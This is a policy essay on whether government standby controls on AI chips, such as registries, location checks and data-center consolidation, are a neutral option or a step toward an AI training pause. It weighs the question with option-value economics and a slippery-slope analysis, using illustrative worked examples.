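# Whether standby controls on AI compute are a neutral option or a step toward a pause

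## What standby controls on AI compute are and what the dispute is about

Standby controls on AI compute are rules, records and devices that a government puts in place now so that it can impose a stricter measure quickly later. AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. The stricter measure people have in mind is usually a halt, which is a binding stop of any length to AI training above some level. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary. The main proposals are to create a government registry of AI chips, check where the chips are, and concentrate large clusters in data centers that officials can monitor. Supporters say these measures only keep a choice open. Critics say they make a halt more likely, favour the largest firms or give governments a tool for other ends. Some people who want a pause also fear that governments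 will settle for being ready to pause instead of pausing.

Chips are the usual target because training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes so many of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip). Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Running the finished model takes only a few GPUs. A government that wants to restrain training can therefore watch a modest number of very large sites, but to restrain a model already trained it would have to find small clusters everywhere. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and most AI chips are in the United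 States.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 in a year at the slowest rate and fewer than 200 at the fastest, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time. Controls that rely on monitoring large clusters will probably become ineffective at some point, but the range is too wide to predict when.

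### What the measures would record or require

A registry is a record, kept by or for a government, of who holds AI chips, how many and where. Officials could build it from chipmakers' sales or holders' declarations. Barnett wants AI developers, at a minimum, to report their hardware stockpiles. A registry of holders would not necessarily show who uses the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that colocation operators, which supply the physical infrastructure for other firms' machines, may know little about who ends up using the computing power.

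Location checks address another weakness of a registry, which is that chips move. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a query. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the server that sent the query. A slow answer is inconclusive because the network may be busy. For the next generation of chips, Barnett proposes a stricter check, an always-on, tamper-resistant mechanism that lets a chip work only if it can prove its location. This goes well beyond keeping a record, because whoever sets the conditions for passing the check gains some control over whether the chip runs.

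Consolidation means gathering AI chips above some cluster size into declared, monitored data centers. Some proposals would start this now. Barnett reserves compulsory consolidation for the regime that would apply once governments had decided to restrain AI. For now, he suggests that they restrict small buyers' direct purchases and steer those buyers toward renting chips through the cloud, so that the hardware stays in a few large sites. This milder version would still change who can buy chips before anyone has ordered a halt.

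Finally, someone has to be able to tell what the gathered chips are doing. Barnett wants governments to fund or mandate hardware mechanisms that can distinguish training from inference (the running of a finished model), though he concedes that these are still only prototypes and demonstrations. If they never become trustworthy, the last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would end everyday use of existing models as well as training of new ones, so how disruptive a future halt would be depends a good deal on whether these mechanisms work.

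### What a halt would need besides

A government could have all of these controls in place without stopping any training runs. A halt also needs an order from someone with the legal power to give it, which some bills would create separately. It needs a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which training is unlawful. It almost certainly needs verification between states too, because a country that stops alone risks falling behind a rival that continues.

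In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outlined technical measures that could support a coordinated halt and suggested that governments might build the capability in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. *The Closing Window* builds on that draft and lists what states would have to do. They would ban training above the threshold, consolidate and monitor large clusters, track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites, and accept inspections, perhaps including of military data centers. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring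 of nuclear sites, as some precedent. A halt of more than a few months would probably also require limits on AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the threshold less effective.

A registry is legally and diplomatically far from a halt, but the two are much closer in the equipment they need. Barnett writes that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is "largely the same as the infrastructure required to halt it". For supporters this is a selling point, because the same chip monitoring would be useful to a government that never wants a halt. Critics can read it as an admission that nobody can build the milder controls without also building most of what a halt requires.

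### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have started to track AI chips for a reason other than standby control. The American measures are meant to keep advanced chips, and the computing power they provide, away from China, but some of these measures would also supply parts that a standby control needs.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to a location-tracking law. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would make chipmakers keep track of where their advanced AI processors are and alert the government to any suspicion that prohibited users have obtained them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security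 mechanism" on covered chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a programme of "periodic" on-site audits, which could be surprise visits but would not have to be. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that smugglers will move the evidence before auditors arrive unless the audits are random or at very short notice.

The Act's prospects depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The push gained force in November, after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes revised drafts that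 drew on four bills, including the Chip Security Act, and notes that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both favoured adding chip restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the four, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, and its updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Match Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

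On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the measures that day, and the final wording could still differ from the committee's text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%.

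The Commerce Department has moved faster than Congress. On 16 November it released an interim rule, in force since 19 November, to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The rule counts linked data centers together. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a tenth of Barnett's lower number for a frontier training run. Chips already installed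 abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

The rule also produces a partial record of chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, and US-headquartered recipients are exempt only if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule's legal basis is less certain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and it had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. It issued the rule before Congress had passed that bill.

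Nvidia has added a private measure. On 30 November, it announced that "neocloud" providers (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from server telemetry and communication delay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large training run might use. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for firms that refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

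None of these measures is a general registry, but Malaysia has proposed something closer to one. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that a planned data center law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. The Jakarta Post reported that he later limited the requirement to GPUs under US export controls. The government does not expect to bring the bill to Parliament until 2027.

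The American measures also would not let a president find American firms' chips, which would be the first step in stopping those firms from training larger models. The measures concern chips abroad, while most AI chips are in American data centers. A House bill described in June by Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) would cover those data centers, but it would only make cloud companies check whether certain foreign entities were training AI there.

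### The positions, and three senses of "neutral"

The claim that standby controls are a neutral option comes mainly from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Barnett argues that his recommendations impose "relatively small costs today" and do not constitute a halt. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an "off-switch" would mean having the capability to shut down all AI development, not actually doing so, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 took a broader version of this position. Economists would call the benefit of standby controls option value, the value of keeping the ability to act later, after learning more. Ordering a halt would exercise the option, and the cost of keeping the option open is its premium.

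MIRI does want the option exercised, however. In the scenario its research agenda favours, the off switch "leads into" an internationally coordinated halt. MIRI's *Summary* of the same work describes humanity building the ability to restrict AI and then likely using it for a long-term halt. This does not refute the neutrality claim, since a fire exit does nothing to start a fire even if its builders firmly expect to need it. But an official who wants the registry and opposes the halt has good reason to ask how the registry is supposed to lead to the halt.

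Critics who see the controls as a step toward a pause make two main arguments. One is a cost-lowering effect, in which a first measure makes a second cheaper, so more people support the second without any new evidence for it. The other is institutional momentum, the tendency of an agency, its staff and its supporters to use or extend the agency's powers.

A separate complaint is that the controls favor incumbents. If governments discourage chip sales to small buyers, those buyers must rent from the large cloud companies, some of which compete with them in building AI.

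Others worry about repurposing, the use of a power or a set of records for something other than its original purpose. For example, a list of who holds the chips, and where, would interest tax authorities, intelligence agencies and a president in a dispute with a particular company.

Some people who want a pause fear that standby controls will become a substitute for one. Ministers who believe they can stop AI development at short notice may let it go further than they otherwise would. This would be an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety device is in place.

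People who call the controls "neutral", or deny it, may therefore be answering different questions:

1. Do the controls change the chance of an unwarranted halt, one that causes more harm than it prevents?
2. Do they change who gains, among firms and among states?
3. Do they change what governments use their powers for?

The answer may differ for each question. A registry that officials kept strictly confidential might do little for the largest firms but still tempt an intelligence agency. A limit on sales to small buyers could shift business to large cloud providers without making a halt more likely. The first question concerns only unwarranted halts. The controls are meant to make a warranted halt possible, meaning one that prevents more harm than it causes, so it would be unfair to count that as bias.

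The fear of substitution fits none of the three questions, since it concerns a warranted halt that never happens. It need not cancel the fear of a slide toward a pause, even though substitution would make a halt less likely and a slide would make one more likely. Risk compensation could lead a government to put off a halt it ought to order, and the same government, with the controls already in place, could order a needless one after a scare. The controls might then make both mistakes more common while leaving the overall chance of a halt unchanged.

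## The option-value argument and a worked example

The idea that a government should pay to keep a choice open comes from economics, where it began as an argument about forests and roads. Economists have worked out fairly exactly when keeping a choice open is worth something, so the case for standby controls can be checked against those conditions.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

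Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner can either develop or preserve. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it later. The future benefits are uncertain, and the planner learns more about them over time. A planner who only compares expected benefits today ignores the chance to decide later with better knowledge, and so undervalues preservation. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made much the same point about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

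Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the result in a two-period model. Let P be what the land will be worth in the second period if the planner preserves it, and D what it will be worth if the planner develops it. The planner knows neither figure in the first period but learns both before the second. In simplified notation,

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

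where E is the expected value, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A planner who waits, learns and then picks the better use gets E[max(P, D)] on average. A planner who picks now gets only the better of the two averages. Option value can be zero but never negative.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, has a forest example with made-up payoffs. Waiting and then preserving the forest is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to preservation forever is worth 190 on average. A planner who waits to find out gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, or 230 on average, so the option value is 40.

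Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back, so building now means giving up the chance to see how prices move first. That lost chance is part of the factory's cost. Fisher showed that this model and the forest model have the same mathematical form. Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes the two. The environmental version measures the value of learning if one preserves, whereas the investment version measures the net value of preserving when learning is possible. An official deciding whether to pay for standby controls needs the net value.

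An option has value only if the future is uncertain, at least one of the choices is hard to undo, and the decision-maker will learn something useful before the option disappears and still be free to act on it. Fisher puts special weight on learning and freedom to act, because each is worthless without the other. People seem to reason this way when the set-up is clear. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in a laboratory test for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later take less irreversible positions now.

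None of this shows that an option is worth what must be given up to keep it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) responded to an economist who doubted that option value is always positive. They attributed his doubt to confusing option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can easily be negative. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that an irreversible action may still be the right one, since irreversibility only lowers its benefits. The size of option value also varies widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, which asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for a year before committing was worth more than 75% of what they would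 pay for the clean-up.

Fisher and Hanemann also discuss a case in which the argument can reverse. If the only way to learn about an irreversible project is to begin it, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells, the case for some development gets stronger. AI may be partly like this, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. That favours standby controls over an immediate halt, because development continues and officials keep learning from it. But it might take a dangerous model to convince officials to use the controls, and by then it may be too late to contain it.

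AI also differs from the forest because a planner can keep the forest by doing nothing, while a government that does nothing about AI chips may lose the ability to find them. Standby controls are therefore closer to buying an option than to keeping one, and the price matters from the start.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett defines preserving the option to restrain AI as keeping major governments able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Because the definition depends on what governments believe, a government could use the same capacity whether it was right or wrong about the danger.

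He identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose this ability, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training threshold | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
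| Dangerous models | Development; public release; release of autonomous models | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; refusal of international verification; weak enforcement |

The hardware problems include smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and chips in military sites that states do not want to declare. Barnett adds that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so preparing for a halt could make it harder to enforce if states took the preparations as a sign that a ban was coming.

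The second group concerns the compute threshold. Distributed training spreads one training run over many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Inference scaling makes a finished model more capable by running it for longer. Better algorithms and new paradigms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Under a halt, governments could try to restrict such research and interview researchers about their work, but researchers might move to countries that do not cooperate.

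Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop one that could, or be modified to do either. Governments would struggle to contain such a model because its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A company that deleted every copy might have no way to prove it to a rival state.

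The political group covers voters and firms that come to rely on AI, company lobbying, weak deterrence, and a world no longer organised around the United States and China.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he is sometimes more pessimistic in the text than in the table. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse but writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He considers the development of a dangerous model almost impossible to undo, and by his account eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly cause it. Two of those eight, the subversion of monitoring and the refusal of verification, could do so even though he rates them as reversible.

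The table also shows what standby controls would not affect. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring mechanisms, tracking AI capabilities and pursuing diplomacy. These measures mostly address the hardware and political pathways. None of them slows algorithmic progress, because his research restrictions would begin only with the halt. Without an order to halt, a registry would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in a large data center that the government already knows about.

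Barnett thinks the window is already closing, citing chip smuggling, legal sales to more countries, published research on distributed training and companies' race to automate AI research. He also argues that governments should act early because no clear point of no return will be visible in advance. This argument conflates two kinds of ignorance. If governments don't know how many untracked chips are too many, they have good reason to start tracking them soon. But they also need to know how to recognise a dangerous model, or they can't exercise the option at the right time. To address this, Barnett proposes requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, possibly with resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants, though he concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

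He claims "relatively small costs today" but gives no figure. Recording chip shipments may well cost little. It is less obvious that limiting sales to small buyers, or requiring chips that work only when they can prove their location, would be cheap. In their 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that the kinds of measures needed for a halt would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI, although they expected regulation after dangerous AI had spread to be much more invasive.

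More broadly, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. Most people could agree with that and still disagree about what is worth giving up to make it possible.

### The baseline sum

In this example, whose numbers are all illustrative, AI development has a 0.1 probability of causing a catastrophe if nobody halts it. The catastrophe would cost 100 and a halt would cost 10. The government finds out in time whether the danger is real and, if it is, tries to impose a halt. Without standby controls the attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, because officials must first find the chips and build the means of monitoring them. With the controls it succeeds with probability 0.8. The premium for having the controls is 1, and a failed attempt adds no cost beyond that of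 the catastrophe.

- Expected loss without controls: 0.1 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100) = 8.2
- Expected loss with controls: 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) + 1 = 3.8

The controls are therefore worth 4.4. More generally, their value is the probability of danger, times the increase in the chance of a successful halt, times the difference between the harm and the cost of a halt, minus the premium. Here that is 0.1 × 0.6 × 90 − 1.

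If only one number changes, the controls remain worthwhile as long as the premium is below 5.4, the probability of danger is above about 2%, or the controls raise the chance of a successful halt by more than 11 percentage points. The case weakens if a halt does more damage. Barnett and Scher say that the research needed to resume safely could take decades, so a loss of 10 from a halt seems low compared with 100 for a catastrophe. If the loss from a halt were 50, the controls would still be worth 2 after the premium.

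The whole gain from the controls depends on learning whether the danger is real. A government that never found out could halt and lose 10, or carry on and accept an expected harm of 0.1 × 100, which is also 10. Being able to halt would gain it nothing, and the premium for the controls would be wasted. If it learned the truth and could always halt successfully, its expected loss would fall to 1, a saving of 9. The controls let it capture 80% of that saving, compared with 20% without them. Officials who can monitor every chip but cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one therefore gain very little from the controls. If they recognised a real danger in time in fewer than about one in five cases, the controls would not be worth their premium.

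Besides timely learning, the sum makes four assumptions:

1. The government orders a halt only when it is warranted. There are no false alarms in the sum, though a false alarm would cost 10 and prevent nothing.
2. The government always orders a warranted halt. In practice, officials who see the danger might still be unwilling to act.
3. The controls do not change the danger. If companies or ministers took more risk because the controls existed, the probability of 0.1 would be too low.
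4. Nobody uses the controls for anything else. Other uses could add benefits as well as harms, and the sum includes neither.

The figures of 0.2 and 0.8 also depend on technology that is only partly available. Barnett and colleagues rated periodic inspections and the tracking of chip shipments as technically ready. They judged that gathering chips into declared data centers would take significant effort, and that secure location tracking built into the chips had no functional prototype. A government that started now would probably get only the easier parts at first, so its chance of success would rise less.

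### When the controls are hard to undo

Standby controls can themselves be irreversible. A registry needs a law, an agency and staff, and all three may outlast the reason for creating them. The value of waiting would then count against building the registry.

Environmental economists met this problem when they applied the theory to pollution. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, noted that two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But policies against it impose sunk costs, which nobody can recover if the damage turns out to be small, and this is a reason to wait. In his simplest model, uncertainty raises the level of damage at which a policy becomes worthwhile. For example, with a discount rate of 4% and a pollution cost that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20%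 a year, the cost must reach twice the level that an ordinary cost-benefit test would require.

The economist Charles Sims lists sunk costs and political inflexibility among the reasons to wait. He observes that together they often outweigh the effect of irreversible environmental damage. He re-examines that result for damage that begins at a tipping point, which is closer to what MIRI fears from AI.

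Suppose the controls also have a lasting cost, and the premium of 1 covers them only until the government learns whether the danger is real. If there is no danger, which has probability 0.9, the government would like to repeal the controls but cannot, so their cost continues. A further cost of about 4.9 in that case would wipe out the whole gain of 4.4, because 0.9 × 4.9 is about 4.4.

The government could also wait and build the controls only if the danger proved real. It would then pay the premium one time in ten and never be stuck with useless controls, but the chips would be harder to find. If controls built late raised the chance of a successful halt only to 0.5, waiting would be worth 0.1 × (0.3 × 90 − 1), or 2.6. Building now would still be better unless controls that the government could not repeal had a lasting cost above 2. The comparison mostly depends on how quickly the controls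 become harder to build, and Barnett and colleagues think that tracking hardware will only get harder with delay.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. A legislature can repeal a registry, even if reluctantly, whereas human extinction is permanent. This difference favours early action if the danger is at all likely, but it favours some controls more than others. A government can stop funding research into monitoring mechanisms at any time, and the research takes years, so there is little reason to delay it. A record of existing chips is also easier to compile before they are resold or moved. There is more reason to hesitate over chips that run only if their location is verified, because the restriction could last as long as the hardware.

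### How better algorithms wear the option out

The controls also lose value over time because algorithmic progress shrinks the clusters they are meant to monitor. This could happen quickly, as Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year.

Suppose a dangerous model first becomes possible with 100,000 chips, and the government monitors clusters of more than 750, roughly the threshold in the Commerce Department's November rule. At the slowest rate, the model would fit on an unmonitored cluster after about four and a half years. At the fastest, it would fit after about 14 months.

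The baseline calculation assumed that the controls would work whenever the government needed them. Suppose instead that a real danger is equally likely to become apparent at any time in the next ten years, and that the controls help only until the model fits on an unmonitored cluster. At the slowest rate, they would be worth about 1.4, down from 4.4. At the fastest rate, they would lose about 0.4, because they wouldn't work for long enough for their benefits to exceed the premium. If they also took two years to build, they would be worth about 0.3 at the slowest rate and would be obsolete before they were ready at the fastest.

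People who say that the window is closing usually conclude that governments should hurry. The calculation supports them if progress is slow enough for the controls to be useful for several years. If progress is very fast, it supports spending the money on something else. The estimates Barnett cites are too far apart to show which case applies.

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would be harder and more intrusive, so the premium would rise. They could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, but if they do so only once the halt begins, the option loses value until then.

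Dangerous models raise a similar problem. Barnett warns that a regime that lets anyone develop one may not preserve the option of future restraint, because governments could not be sure of containing the model afterwards. To keep that option, a government must block such a model before anyone trains it. If it cannot tell which training run will produce one, ordering the halt may be the only sure way to do so.

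## How a registry makes a later halt cheaper to order

The baseline sum assumed that a government with standby controls would order a halt only when the danger was real. But controls that make a halt easier to carry out may also change how many people vote for one, even if nobody learns anything new about AI. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains how one decision can raise support for another in this way. It defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Everyone may see the difference between A and B clearly, and enough of them may still choose B.

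### From gun registration to confiscation

In Volokh's main example, A is gun registration and B is confiscation. If a government bans guns without knowing who owns them, it has to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will ignore the ban. Searching every home would be expensive and would anger even some people who own no guns and might otherwise support the ban. With a register, the police need to visit only the registered owners who have not handed in their guns. Some voters who thought a ban was not worth the trouble may now support it. This is the cost-lowering effect, in which A reduces the cost of making B work, not the political difficulty of passing it.

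Registration could also remove a legal obstacle. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the police to search every home for guns, but an entry in a gun register might give a magistrate probable cause to issue a warrant for that owner's home. Volokh concedes that some judges might disagree. If judges accepted the entry as probable cause, the registration law would have expanded the power to search without mentioning searches.

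He lists four other routes from registration to confiscation, including changes in public attitudes and political momentum, but finds only the two cost effects fairly plausible for guns.

Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Pete Shields, who founded the group that became Handgun Control, Inc., described such a sequence openly in 1976. "We're going to have to take one step at a time," he said, with registration as the second step and a near-total handgun ban as the last. Volokh admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause any of the three confiscations, because nobody can observe the same place without the register. His list also leaves out places where registration did not lead to confiscation, so it shows that confiscation can follow registration but not how often it does.

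### Why nobody has to reason badly

Volokh's clearest example is police cameras on street lamps. In his invented electorate, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or stored recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each pro-camera group think any system costs too much, so a proposal for the full system would fail with 42% of the vote, while one for basic cameras would pass with 56%. A few years later, nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but all of the 60% support adding face recognition because the cameras, the expensive part, are already in place.

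The slippery slope works only if some voters like the middle position least. Otherwise, the moderates could side with one extreme to get basic cameras and with the other to stop there. But a voter who thinks cameras are a waste of money may reasonably say that, once the city has them, it should use them as much as possible.

Voters may also dislike the middle position because people flout it. Volokh calls this an enforcement-need slippery slope. In his example, some people would rather keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned they want strict enforcement, because they think widespread contempt for the law is worse than the ban. A change needs 55% of the vote. A strict ban gets 50% and fails. A lenient ban passes with 60%, strict enforcement then passes with 60%, and a return to legal marijuana gets only 50%. William Howard Taft similarly opposed Prohibition beforehand because he thought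 it would be hard to enforce, then upheld harsh measures to enforce it, including warrantless wiretaps.

Something similar has happened with AI chips, where limits on sales to China led to November's rule on rentals abroad. The Chip Security Act is still a bill, and Rehman already wants stricter inspections and much faster action than its deadlines require. Closing loopholes tends to produce better information about where the chips are and who uses them, which would make a halt easier to order, though none of these measures is itself a step to a halt.

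### A vote on chips

Suppose a legislature votes on a chip registry and later on a halt, each by simple majority, and its members fall into four blocs. The blocs' shares are invented.

| Bloc | Share | Registry | Halt without a registry | Halt with a registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt supporters, who want a halt at any cost | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pragmatists, who dislike a registry but would back a halt once it is cheap | 25% | No | No | Yes |
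| Smuggling hawks, who want a registry to stop smuggling and never want a halt | 25% | Yes | No | No |
| Opponents of both | 20% | No | No | No |
| Total in favour | | 55% | 30% | 55% |

The registry passes with the votes of the halt supporters and the hawks. The pragmatists then switch to supporting a halt, which raises support for it from 30% to 55% without any new evidence of danger.

The pragmatists are consistent when they oppose a registry and then support a halt once the registry exists. Suppose a working halt is worth 4 to them and a registry is a loss of 6. A registry alone would leave them 6 worse off, and a registry followed by a halt would leave them 2 worse off, so they vote against the registry. Once it exists, they have already taken that loss, and a halt would leave them 4 better off.

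The legislature ends up with both measures, although 70% of it, everyone but the halt supporters, would rather have neither. Had the hawks foreseen the second vote, they could have prevented this by opposing the registry, which would then have failed with 30%. But they would have lost a measure against smuggling that they thought good in itself. Volokh calls this loss the slippery slope inefficiency.

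Whether the 70% could undo the result depends on when the registry's costs arise. If most of them come at the start, the pragmatists have no reason to go back, and only 45% want to lift the halt. If most recur every year, as the cost of monthly reporting does, the pragmatists would be better off with neither measure, and a majority would support repealing both. The two repeals would have to come as a package, because the pragmatists would not vote to lift the halt and keep the registry.

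The example also works only if there are enough pragmatists. If they were 15% of the legislature and the opponents 30%, a halt would get only 45% of the vote. A president or an agency might also order a halt without a vote. Volokh thought much of his analysis might apply to executive decisions, though he did not examine them closely. In that case the pragmatists who matter might be a few senior officials.

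The hawks, at least, have real counterparts. Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to advance the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at limiting China's access to American technology. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, jointly demanded stronger export controls. Their public case is about China, so it doesn't show how any of them would vote on a halt.

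Halt supporters have said openly that they want chip tracking to come before a halt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), subtitled "Building the Pause Button", presents tracking chips and clusters as part of the means to a global pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement that would forbid members to use state-of-the-art chips for excessively risky training runs. The first phase would set up unique IDs and a registry for those chips.

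Volokh argues that it can be rational to presume against even modest proposals from groups that also want radical ones. This rule would be falsely reassuring about chip tracking, because most of the pressure for it comes from politicians who talk about China. A registry built by people who never thought about a halt would make one just as easy to order.

He suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure would give the government, and what else these would make easier. For the Chip Security Act, the tools and experience may matter most. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives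 told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

People who doubt that tracking works have reason to doubt that a halt would work. A few years of successful tracking would remove those doubts. A failed scheme would make voters more sceptical of anything larger, as Volokh notes of pilot programmes in general.

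### Whether the extra halts would be warranted

Supporters of standby controls can accept most of this, since the controls are meant to make a halt easier to order. Barnett calls his recommendations "initial infrastructure that would make restraint possible if it were ever judged necessary". Making a halt possible almost certainly makes one more likely, so the dispute is about whether the extra halts would be warranted.

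A halt can be warranted even if it passes with no new evidence of danger. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100, that a halt would cost 10 in lost benefits, that halts always succeed, and that without a registry the government must spend another 10 on finding the chips. A halt is then worth ordering if the probability of catastrophe is above 20% without a registry, or above 10% with one. At 15%, a halt is worth ordering only if the registry exists, although the evidence is the same in both cases. The pragmatists in the legislature may be responding to this lower threshold.

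Some of the extra halts would probably still be bad, because making a halt easier to order removes some protection against mistakes. If the true probability were 5% and officials believed it was 15%, they would order a needless halt only if they had the registry.

A registry also cuts only the cost of enforcement. The benefits lost in a halt would still fall on AI companies, their customers and people who would have gained from better models, and officials may give these losses too little weight. If officials counted only half of the losses, they would order a halt when the risk exceeded 5% with a registry, although the right threshold is 10%. Without a registry, the cost of finding the chips would raise their threshold to 15%. That is still below the right threshold of 20%, but it would prevent halts over small risks.

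How much this matters depends on how much damage a halt does. In the baseline calculation, the controls were worth 4.4 and a needless halt would do damage of 10, so the controls would have to raise the chance of a needless halt by 44 percentage points to lose all their value. If the damage were 50, the controls would be worth 2, and a rise of 4 points would be enough. People who expect a halt to last for decades therefore have more reason to worry that the controls make one more likely than people who expect it to last a few months.

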